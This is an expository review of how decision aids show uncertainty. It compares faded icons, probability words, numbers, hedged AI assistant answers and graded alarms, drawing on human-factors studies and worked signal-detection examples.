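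A small average benefit from adding numbers doesn't rule out that they are valuable when the icons aren't faded. The experiment did test numbers alone, contrary to the blog's complaint, because one condition showed a solid icon with a written probability. Numbers should help most there, since an unlabelled solid icon gives players no indication of confidence, while with the other methods they could already get the probability from the icon. If labels improved scores by 8 points with solid icons and by nothing with the other three methods, the average improvement over all four would be only 2 points.

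### Shooting earlier, at less likely missiles

Bisantz and colleagues also found that when people saw the probabilities, either as transparency or as numbers, they fired at objects that were farther from the city and had a lower probability of being missiles.

A solid icon makes it hard for players to choose their own response criterion. The icon changes from a bird to a missile only when a missile becomes the most likely identity, which can't happen while its probability is below 33%. Players who shoot at whatever looks like a missile are in effect using the designer's criterion, but they could choose a different one if they saw the probabilities.

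Suppose that letting a missile through is four times as bad as destroying a harmless object. If this is the last chance to fire, the player should fire whenever the probability of a missile is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from firing and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from holding fire. The player should therefore fire, even though the solid icon would show a bird.

But a player who fires early gives up the chance to learn more. Suppose waiting a few seconds would reveal what the object is, but there's a probability q that the player will be too busy with other objects to get back to it in time. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1.2 × q, against 0.7 for firing now, so firing now is better only if q is above 58%. At a missile probability of 60%, the threshold is 17%.

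| Probability of a missile | Cost of firing now | Cost of waiting | Fire now if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 × q | 58% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 × q | 17% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.6 × q | 3% |

So firing early at objects that are unlikely to be missiles makes sense for a badly overloaded player but is wasteful for one with time to spare. The finding is good evidence that players noticed the probabilities and acted on them, but it doesn't prove that they did so well. In real air defence, a harmless object could be an airliner, so a display that encouraged crews to fire sooner could be dangerous.

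Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether pictures of uncertainty make people more cautious. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues set out to explain why such pictures do so in some studies but not in others. In one earlier experiment they cite, people deciding whether to flee a wildfire evacuated more often when they read the risk as text than when they saw it on a map, at least without time pressure. In the missile game, players became more cautious whether the probability was shown by transparency or as a number, so the cause was more likely the probability itself than the way it was shown.

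### Reading icons in a cockpit

*Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits* (Kolbeinsson, 2013), a thesis from the University of Skövde in Sweden, measured how accurately people read the icons, whereas the radar study and the missile game measured people's decisions. Participants flew a simulator while judging how much uncertainty each icon represented and how confident they were in their reading. Two of the three icon sets were degraded icons from earlier research. Kolbeinsson designed the third, which changed in shape and colour.

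People read the new icons much more accurately than the degraded ones and were slightly more confident about them. Their readings of the degraded icons varied more, and they made more errors with them even without time pressure or distraction, so haste can't be the only cause. Kolbeinsson also found problems in the research behind the degraded icons that he thought serious enough to call its general approach into question. He recommends that designers consider alternatives such as shape change, but the new icons also changed colour, so shape may not account for all of the improvement.

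People can misread degraded icons and still make good decisions with them, perhaps partly because most misreadings don't change the decision. The operator in the earlier example is 70% sure that a contact is friendly, and should accept "hostile" only when the aid's confidence is above 70%. Suppose this operator's errors in reading a blurred icon follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

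| Aid's confidence in "hostile" | Chance of reading it as below 70% | Chance the contact is hostile | Extra mistakes per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 63% | 4 |
| 90% | 2% | 79% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 89% | 0.5 |

The last column multiplies the chance of a misreading by the harm it does. At 80%, a misreading leads the operator to treat the contact as friendly, which raises the chance of error by 26 percentage points, from 37% to 63%. The chance of a misreading is 16%, so the result is about 4 points. At 95%, a misreading would do much more harm, but it almost never happens.

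A perfectly legible number would prevent those mistakes but could add little more. If reading it takes time that the operator needs for other contacts, the benefit could easily disappear. This may be why numbers added so little in the missile game. It would also fit *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), in which Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch found that the display format made little difference to performance in a decision task.

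Degraded icons do worse in this calculation if people misread them in a consistent direction. An operator who always reads a blurred icon as 20 points less certain than it is will overrule the aid whenever it shows "hostile" at 80%, and would make 26 extra mistakes in 100 instead of 4. Practice with feedback could correct such an error, but a first-time user wouldn't have had any practice.

### Which properties look uncertain?

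It helps first-time users if an icon suggests doubt without an explanation. *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, 2012) tested how well eleven visual properties do this. The 72 participants were students and professionals who knew about mapping. They saw sets of three simple symbols, with the top one labelled uncertain and the bottom one certain, and rated how logical each sequence was from 1 to 7. Only one property changed within a set, and every set appeared in both orders.

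Fuzziness, location (how far a mark was from the centre of the symbol) and lightness did best, with average ratings above 5. Arrangement, size and transparency averaged between 4 and 5. Colour saturation, hue, orientation and shape all scored below 4. The low score for saturation was surprising because cartographers had often recommended it for showing uncertainty. People found it logical for a fuzzier or lighter symbol to mean less certainty, but not the reverse.

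On this evidence, blurring is a better choice than transparency. Another weakness of transparency is that people can recognise it only if they can see something through the icon. On an empty black radar screen, a half-transparent white icon just looks grey. Over a map, the same icon would take on the colours behind it, so the aid's confidence in a contact could seem to change as the contact crossed a coastline.

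Shape and hue were among the worst properties in MacEachren and colleagues' study, while icons that changed in shape and colour did best in Kolbeinsson's. Both results can hold because the studies set different tasks. MacEachren and colleagues asked whether a change suggested uncertainty, and a triangle doesn't naturally suggest more doubt than a square. Kolbeinsson asked people how much uncertainty an icon represented, so they had to tell the levels apart. It is much easier to tell a triangle from a square than one level of blur from the next.

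A blurred icon may be easier to understand at first sight, while a set of distinct shapes may be easier to read once people have learned it. An outline with more and more gaps might offer some of both advantages, but this would need testing. Military designers have less freedom with shape and colour because standard NATO map symbols already use them to show identity, with a red diamond for a hostile unit and a blue rectangle for a friendly one.

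In a second experiment, MacEachren and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two regions of a simple map, each with nine symbols, and click on the one that was less certain overall. Fuzzy symbols and lighter symbols worked about equally well, in both speed and accuracy. The researchers also compared geometric symbols with pictorial ones, such as a traffic light or an hourglass. Accuracy was similar, but people took an average of 3.8 seconds with the pictorial symbols and 3.1 seconds with the geometric ones.

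These symbols represented only uncertainty. A degraded hostile icon also has to show identity, and MacEachren and colleagues leave open how best to combine the two in one symbol. Fuzziness might score well on a plain circle but badly on an aircraft silhouette that the operator needs to recognise.

### When the doubtful contact is the one to look at

Fading makes the least certain contacts the hardest to see, a problem that none of these ratings would reveal. Those contacts are often the ones where a person can contribute most. In the Army's 1985 air defence experiment, people under a heavy load contributed as much as usual only when the computer directed them to the aircraft it was least sure about. Fading the computer's best guess draws attention away from uncertain contacts. Fading by missile probability is easier to defend, since the objects that disappear are the ones that probably aren't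 missiles, but an object with a 20% chance of being a missile can still be worth shooting at.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, considered this problem for a headset that draws a box around a possible target. They were concerned that making the box fuzzy or transparent could make it harder to see, so they sensibly left it intact and put the aid's estimate above it, as a bar or a row of ten dots. Both showed the probability that the target was an enemy, where empty meant certainly a friend and full meant certainly an enemy. In a virtual-reality test with 29 soldiers in the final analysis, they found little evidence that either version changed the overall error rate compared with the plain box.

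Designers could also fade the icon and let people call up the number when they want it. The success of switching in the missile game seems to favour this idea, but *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Its participants used a tactical map that showed the identities of targets an AI had recognised, with the uncertainty given either in a written label or through a dot that they had to hover over for details. The group was small, but users had a better awareness of the situation with the labels, probably because they could see the probabilities without having to look for them. In the missile game, players chose between whole displays, and those who never touched the switch still had an icon to act on. A number that appears only on request may not help an operator who has no time to ask for it.

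## What do people understand when an aid says "likely" or "I'm not sure"?

An aid could instead express its confidence in words, such as "likely hostile", so that the operator doesn't have to call up a number. Intelligence analysts have long worked this way, and they learned early that people can interpret the same phrase very differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced it, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins reports in *Words of estimative probability* that when Kent asked members of the board responsible for such estimates, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

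### A curve instead of a number

Most people use "likely" for a range of probabilities, so asking them what number it stands for gives an incomplete answer. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes each term with a membership function, a curve that shows how well the word fits each probability from 0 to 1. The curve's height is 0 where the word doesn't fit at all, 1 where it definitely fits, and in between for doubtful cases.

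*Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) measured these curves without using numbers. A computer showed twenty graduate students a phrase above a spinner, a disc with a yellow and a red sector. The students moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of a pointer landing on yellow. "Likely" appeared with six spinners, on which yellow covered between 50% and 95% of the disc. In another version, the students saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better.

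The table below gives membership functions for "likely" for two imaginary readers, using the same six spinners.

| Chance of yellow | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reader B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

To reduce a curve to one number, we can take an average of the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each of them:

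typical value = Σ[p × μ(p)] / Σμ(p)

Here μ(p) is the membership value at probability p. The result is 75% for reader A and 64% for reader B. Suppose both are 70% sure that a contact is friendly when the aid labels it "likely hostile". Combining the odds as before gives a 56% chance that the contact is hostile for reader A and 43% for reader B, so they should make opposite decisions on the same evidence.

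Rapoport and colleagues found that each student's curves were stable between sessions but differed substantially between students. One model of how "very" changes a phrase squares every membership value, so 0.4 falls to 0.16 while 1 stays at 1, and the phrase covers a narrower range. They found that this model described the answers of 7 students. The effects of "rather" were unsystematic, and no model described them. A designer who builds a scale from "rather likely", "likely" and "very likely" therefore can't assume that users will understand the steps as evenly spaced.

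### How far readers disagree

Much larger samples are now available for the simpler question of which number people attach to a phrase. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) contains the answers of more than 5,000 people who put a percentage on each of 19 phrases in an online quiz. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how widely the answers varied. For "likely", the median was 75%, and the middle 80% of people answered between 60% and 85%. Nearly everyone agreed on "about even". Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", with the middle 80% between 25% and 80%.

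People's interpretations of "likely" had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the same as the reading error assumed for blurred icons in the previous section. But disagreement over a word probably does more harm, because an operator's understanding of it is stable. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 65% when the aid means 80% will err in the same direction every time.

The quiz may understate the problem. Its participants chose to take part, most were British or American, and only 40 described themselves as not fluent in English. The crews in a coalition operation would be more mixed.

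Some people may also misread a phrase. Kucharski's own analysis excludes the most extreme answers because a few people might have mistaken "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". Thimons kept them, and the answers for "highly unlikely" were more spread out than those for "unlikely". The two opposite phrases differ by only two letters, so people could confuse them on a crowded screen.

### Rare events and serious ones

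The same reader can also understand the same word differently in different situations. People tend to take a word to mean a higher probability when it describes something common than when it describes something rare. They also tend to take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is serious, which researchers have usually shown with illnesses.

Both habits can make an operator count the same consideration twice. Suppose hostile contacts are rare, and the aid has already allowed for that when it reports "likely hostile", meaning 75%. An operator who knows how rare they are might take "likely" to mean only 65%. In the running example, the operator then puts the chance of a hostile contact at 44% instead of 56% and wrongly overrules the aid.

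The severity of missing a missile, by contrast, should affect the response criterion, by giving the operator a reason to act on weaker evidence. If it also makes "likely" sound like 85%, the operator counts it twice, once in the probability and again in the criterion. A percentage won't stop the operator from worrying about a miss, but it does keep the two judgments separate.

### Words that push in opposite directions

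An aid that calculates a 20% probability that an aircraft is hostile could display "a small chance that this contact is hostile" or "doubtful that this contact is hostile". The first phrase draws attention to a possible attack, and the second to the reasons for not expecting one.

Psychologists call this property directionality. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) built on an earlier suggestion that most phrases are either positive or negative, regardless of the number they imply. The study found that a phrase's curve could predict its direction. Positive phrases had peaks above 50% and a longer tail towards low probabilities, and negative phrases showed the reverse pattern. "A small chance" is unusual because it is positive but names a low probability.

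A phrase's direction matters most when the decision is close. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed for the missile game, a probability of 20% leaves the decision exactly balanced. Whoever wrote the display's phrase could then in effect decide it. Numbers don't fully solve this, since "20% hostile" and "80% friendly" also emphasise different things. But a designer can show both figures in little space, while an operator who reads "a small chance" and "doubtful" together will probably wonder which to believe.

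### Speaking in words and listening for numbers

People usually prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives the example of a doctor who finds it easier to tell a patient that flu is likely than to come up with a figure such as 70%. Some speakers may also prefer words because they are harder to prove wrong.

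Neither reason applies to a target identifier that has already calculated a probability. The user is always the listener, so on this evidence the aid should display the number. Teigen mentions one objection, that a numerical estimate can look more scientific and exact than it is. The Navy officers who preferred bars to numbers had the same worry.

### Official scales

Intelligence agencies have tried to keep the words and fix their meanings. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) gives analysts seven steps, each with a range of probabilities. The UK's probability yardstick is similar. The table compares both scales with the quiz answers. (For "highly unlikely" and "highly likely", the American ranges are those for "very unlikely" and "very likely".)

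| Phrase | US range | UK range | Quiz median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 0–5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | Not used | 40–50% | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% | 95% | 90–99% |

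The scales fit ordinary usage fairly well at the top. Lower down, people take the words to mean less than the agencies intend, and the median answer for "highly unlikely" falls below the British range. People take "realistic possibility", however, to mean more than the agencies intend. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the phrase often appears in headlines, where few readers will know that it has an official definition. It's also a positive phrase, and if positive phrases tend to peak above 50%, the agencies may have chosen one that readers will always understand as more than they mean.

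Readers understand a probability word better when its numerical range is printed beside it. In a 2019 experiment with the ICD 203 terms, readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)". Showing the range in a box only when readers hovered over the word did not substantially improve their interpretations. This fits the tactical-map study, in which people did better with written labels than with dots they had to hover over.

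Readers departed from the range about a third of the time even when it was in front of them, possibly because people find it hard to suppress the meaning a word normally has for them. Agencies could instead measure membership functions and assign each word the range that readers already give it. But people's vocabularies overlap so little that no single scale will suit everyone. When 29 American students each listed the seven phrases they would use to cover the range from 0% to 100%, they produced 102 different phrases in total.

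A second weakness would remain even if every operator knew the scale. Under ICD 203, an aid would display "likely" whether it was 60% or 75% sure. If the aid disagrees with an operator who is 70% sure that a contact is friendly, the operator should overrule it at 60% and follow it at 75%, but can't tell from the word which applies. If the designer has to add numbers in brackets anyway, "likely (75%)" is more useful than "likely (55–80%)".

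### "I'm not sure, but..."

AI assistants built on large language models have made verbal confidence common because they answer in text. Users who see no confidence figure have to judge an answer by its wording, as participants did in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024). This is risky because the models often sound more certain than they should.

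*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging helps. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some of them saw only unhedged answers. For the rest, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the web.

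First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant. The AI was very unreliable, and people without it got 74% right, so the first-person hedges did little more than bring accuracy back to that level.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a correct one. To see how the hedges could have helped, we can calculate a rough d′ from the averages that Kim and colleagues report, counting hits and false alarms as before.

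| Group and type of answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 78% | 35% | 1.15 |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

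Within the first-person group, a hedge made people less willing to accept an answer but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d′), as expected when hedges are placed at random. The difference between this group and people who saw no hedges at all was larger. The first-person group caught more errors, even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps seeing some hedges reminded them that the AI could be wrong, so they checked every answer more carefully. With only four correct and four wrong answers, though, the differences in d′ could partly reflect chance, and Kim and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

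The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge cost 3 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability q, the average effect of a random hedge is:

−3.0 × q + 8.4 × (1 − q)

Adding first-person hedges at random raises accuracy only when q, the share of answers the AI gets right, is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%, because they lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, a random hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 points in the first person and 9 points in the impersonal form. Hedging a good aid's answers therefore makes sense only if the hedges appear mainly on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

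Participants spent about two minutes on each question, and some said they had followed a link or searched the web because of a hedge. A radar operator has no time to check, and so can respond to "I'm not sure" only by shifting the criterion.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual statements and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after reading an AI's response. Across both kinds of statement, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one with words such as "undoubtedly". Hedging therefore reduced the influence of an AI that was always right on the factual statements. Assertive wording was also less persuasive than neutral wording, so a designer can't assume that stronger words will always produce more reliance.

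### Numbers against words in AI advice

Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) compared numerical and verbal explanations in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance*. A classification algorithm gave 441 non-expert participants advice with explanations that were numerical (such as a measure of its certainty), verbal (like those a language model might write), or both. Explanations improved reliance and the accuracy of decisions. Numbers helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty justified. Verbal explanations increased reliance, including over-reliance, and the combination increased both reliance and blind trust.

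In signal detection terms, numbers seem to have improved sensitivity, while words mainly shifted the criterion towards acceptance. This is probably the best recent evidence for numbers, but it isn't a clean test of "80%" against "likely", because a verbal explanation can also give reasons for an answer, and reasons can persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

A much larger comparison took place in June 2025. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of six designs:

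- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree

Before learning whether the answer was right, people gave the labels the highest trust ratings and the percentages the lowest. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared once they learned the truth. The level of confidence also made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this gap depended on the format, so a fall from 85% to 30% apparently affected perceived accuracy no more than a change from "high" to "low".

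These results provide little evidence about which format would lead to better decisions, because the experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, and nobody had to act on an answer. Many of the answers were wrong, so low trust in the percentages wasn't necessarily a fault. Each person also saw only one screenshot, and 30% might look much more alarming to someone who has just seen a series of answers at 85% or more. The confident sentences always appeared with source icons, so their effect is hard to isolate.

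Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentage measured, a problem that the research on "likely" doesn't address. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

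People can agree on what 85% means and still disagree about what is 85% likely. This risk is smaller for a combat identification aid, whose answer is a single word such as "hostile". A long chatbot answer may contain one doubtful date among twenty sound facts, and a reader can't identify that date from "85%" or "I'm not sure" at the top. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that picks out the uncertain passages, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with this system.

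### When to use a word

Supporters of words argue that words are quick and natural, and that a vague word suits a vague estimate. The claim about speed is doubtful, because in timed tests published in 1989, people picked the higher or lower of two probabilities faster when they saw numbers than when they saw phrases. Words do have an advantage in conversation, where a hedge fits into the sentence and the reader can't easily overlook it.

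The argument from vagueness is better, since "73%" would be misleading if the aid had little evidence for it. But a designer can express vagueness in numbers too. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) mentions ranges, such as a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, as one alternative to a phrase. A range shows the user how vague the estimate is. With "likely", the user can't tell how much of the vagueness comes from the aid's estimate and how much from the word itself.

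There is a strong case for displaying the number when an aid calculates a well-calibrated probability. The designer should say what the number refers to, for instance "right in 75 of 100 cases like this", and can add a word if users want one. If a language model has no trustworthy figure to display, a precise percentage would make its guess seem better founded than it is. A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" is a reasonable choice in that case, provided it appears mostly on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

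## How many levels of confidence should a display show?

Replacing "75%" with "likely" changes a display's format and also reduces the number of confidence levels it can show. That number is the display's specificity. A whole-number percentage has 101 levels, from 0% to 100%. The American intelligence scale has seven, a traffic light has three, and a plain alarm has two, on and off. An experiment that compares a traffic light with a percentage therefore changes both format and specificity, and the specificity may matter more than the colours.

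### What coarse grading hides

Suppose an aid labels a series of contacts "hostile" and gives its confidence as 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, each equally often. Three operators also look at the contacts for themselves. One is always 60% sure that a contact is friendly, another 70% and the third 80%. Suppose also that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the operators know how often contacts at each confidence level turn out to be hostile. The table shows how many mistakes each operator would make in 1,000 contacts if they combined the odds as before.

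| Display | Operator 60% sure | Operator 70% sure | Operator 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 323 | 410 | 478 |
| Two levels, divided at 70% | 323 | 325 | 342 |
| Three levels, divided at 60% and 80% | 302 | 348 | 313 |
| Percentage | 302 | 325 | 313 |

The percentage is never worse than the other displays, but each coarser display works just as well for some operators. An operator who is 70% sure only needs to know whether the aid's confidence is above or below 70%, and a two-level display with its boundary at 70% shows that. The three-level display puts 65% and 75% in the same band, where the contact is about equally likely to be hostile or friendly. This operator makes 23 more mistakes with three levels than with two.

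An operator may be nearly certain about one contact and have no idea about the next, so the confidence at which it makes sense to follow the aid changes each time. Two levels would be enough if every operator were always 70% sure, but no fixed boundary can match a threshold that changes. A crew also can't use a coarse display to rank two contacts in the same band, which matters when it can investigate only one.

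### Finer forecasts and finer icons

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when their probabilities are made coarser. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts on geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers coarsened these numbers to match common verbal scales, including the ones recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even though it could have helped by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

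Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that broad categories discard the judgments of the most accurate forecasters in particular. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events. It might matter there because a small difference in probability can change the right decision. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should act whenever the probability is above about 2%. The lowest step on the American scale covers 1% to 5%, so it includes both cases that call for action and cases that don't.

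These results concern the information in a forecast, but readers may not use all of it. Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch tested this in *Displaying uncertainty* (2005). In three experiments, participants made simulated stock purchases using uncertain information about which stocks would be profitable. The researchers varied the format (blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of these) and the number and size of the steps. Format made little difference, but people did better with finer steps. This suggests that the number of levels a display can show matters more than whether it uses an icon or a number.

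In a fourth experiment, participants produced membership functions for three of the formats. The curves were very similar across formats and people, and their shapes were closely related to the meanings the designers intended. This result is more encouraging than that of Rapoport and colleagues, in whose study students produced quite different curves for the same phrase. Perhaps a word is easier to interpret when it belongs to a fixed set of steps.

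Two experiments published in 1991 used a task closer to identifying aircraft than buying stocks is. People classified stimuli as "friend" or "foe" with an aid that showed the probability of a foe in two, four, six or eight levels. In the harder experiment, people with two levels were worse at telling friends from foes, but eight levels caused no such loss. With every aid, people were too ready to answer "foe" when the probability of a foe was only about 20%, so finer grading didn't correct this bias.

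The extra levels did cost time. Between four and eight levels, the times for correct and unsure responses followed Hick's law:

response time = a + b × log₂(number of levels)

Here a and b are constants, and every doubling of the number of levels adds the same delay, b. The formula may not apply to a confidence level shown as a percentage, because people read the digits rather than learn 101 separate signals.

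In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) reused their dot images and found that people did about equally well whether the aid gave a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. But the aid was again right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

### Traffic lights against decimals

A recent experiment shows that a coarse code can help in one case and do harm in another. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people play customer service agents online, matching ten customer emails to prewritten replies. For each email, an AI ranked eight possible replies and used either a decimal or a traffic light to show how well each one fitted. Participants knew that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. On the two emails where it was wrong, the correct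 reply was its second choice.

| | Item VI | Item IX |
|---|---|---|
| AI's first choice (wrong) | 0.50, yellow | 0.57, yellow |
| AI's second choice (correct) | 0.24, red | 0.43, yellow |
| Correct answers with decimals | 51 of 53 | 35 of 53 |
| Correct answers with lights | 43 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

The colour coding may explain this. On item IX, the AI scored the wrong reply 0.14 higher, but both replies were yellow, so people couldn't see its preference and had to compare the replies themselves. On item VI, the scores differed by 0.26, but a colour boundary fell between them and exaggerated the gap, and the red light may have put people off the correct reply.

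The scores don't fully explain the results, though. People who saw decimals did much better on item VI than on item IX, even though the numbers on item VI favoured the wrong reply more strongly. The correct reply to the email in item VI was presumably easier to recognise. Markus and colleagues didn't randomise the order of the emails or which of them had an uncertain recommendation, so they can't separate the effect of the coding from that of the email's difficulty.

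The decimals group also did better on item IV (51 of 53, against 41 of 51), and the researchers don't know why. They first name items IV and IX as the ones the AI got wrong, but then give the scores for VI and IX, so "IV" is probably a slip for "VI". Over all ten emails, people chose the correct reply 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights. The average workload rating was slightly higher with lights, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

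### Graded alarms

Designers of alarms have debated the number of levels for decades. They usually set an alarm to go off on weak evidence so that it doesn't miss anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators start to ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which has several levels of alert for different probabilities of danger. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the graded alerts in the 1988 study helped people respond to the monitored events when their other task was difficult, but didn't improve their performance on the other task. The 1988 study had only four participants.

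Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, ran a larger test with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, using only the system's light, and lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. They had practised beforehand and knew how often each light was right.

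All three systems flagged 68 containers and showed a green light for the rest. The two-level system marked every flagged container red. The three-level system divided them into red and yellow, and the four-level system divided them into red, amber and yellow.

| System | Share of flagged containers that were faulty | Containers repaired | Expected mistakes | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
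| Two levels | Red 43% | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Three levels | Red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 22 | 17 |
| Four levels | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 18 | 17 |

The last two columns are calculations from the other figures. "Expected mistakes" assumes that people couldn't tell faulty containers from sound ones when the alarm showed the same light for both. The fewest possible mistakes come from repairing a container only when it is more likely than not to be faulty. With two levels, this means ignoring the alarm.

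Wiczorek and colleagues found the same order in the students' actual mistakes, which were fewest with four levels and most frequent with two. The graded systems reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults.

The advantage of four levels over three is odd, because the lowest possible number of mistakes is the same for both. The four-level system's amber light is right half the time, so it makes no difference whether people repair those containers. The benefit probably came from probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alerts they expect to be real. Yellow lights, the weakest alerts, were right 29% of the time in the three-level system, and students repaired 23% of those containers, although they would have lost fewer points by repairing none. In the four-level system, yellow lights were right only 18% of the time, and students repaired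 almost none of those containers.

If that is the reason, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold should work too. An experiment published in 2020 tested this with 60 students and the same plant, though some of the students may also have been in the 2014 study. Its strict two-level alarm went off only for containers that the four-level system would have marked red or amber. People responded to nearly all of its alarms and rarely responded without one. They missed fewer faults than people with any other system, even though the strict alarm missed more faults than the other systems did. By the calculation above, someone who always follows this alarm would make 17 mistakes, which is also the lowest number possible with four levels.

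This solution depends on the penalties. If a missed fault were ten times as bad as a needless repair, people should repair whenever the chance of a fault is above 9%, and so at every yellow light. The strict alarm would then be a poor choice, because it would miss about 7 of the 30 faulty containers.

Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Balaud and Manzey suggest that four is the best number, which is reasonable advice for a similar task, but different boundaries or penalties could easily change the answer.

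### When people can look for themselves

The students in these experiments could only obey or ignore a light. In a 2014 experiment in the same simulated plant, some participants could also inspect a container before deciding. Those who couldn't inspect made fewer mistakes with three levels than with two. Those who could did equally well with both, because they inspected nearly every container that the two-level alarm flagged. With the three-level alarm, they inspected only 37% of the containers with a red light and got more of their other work done.

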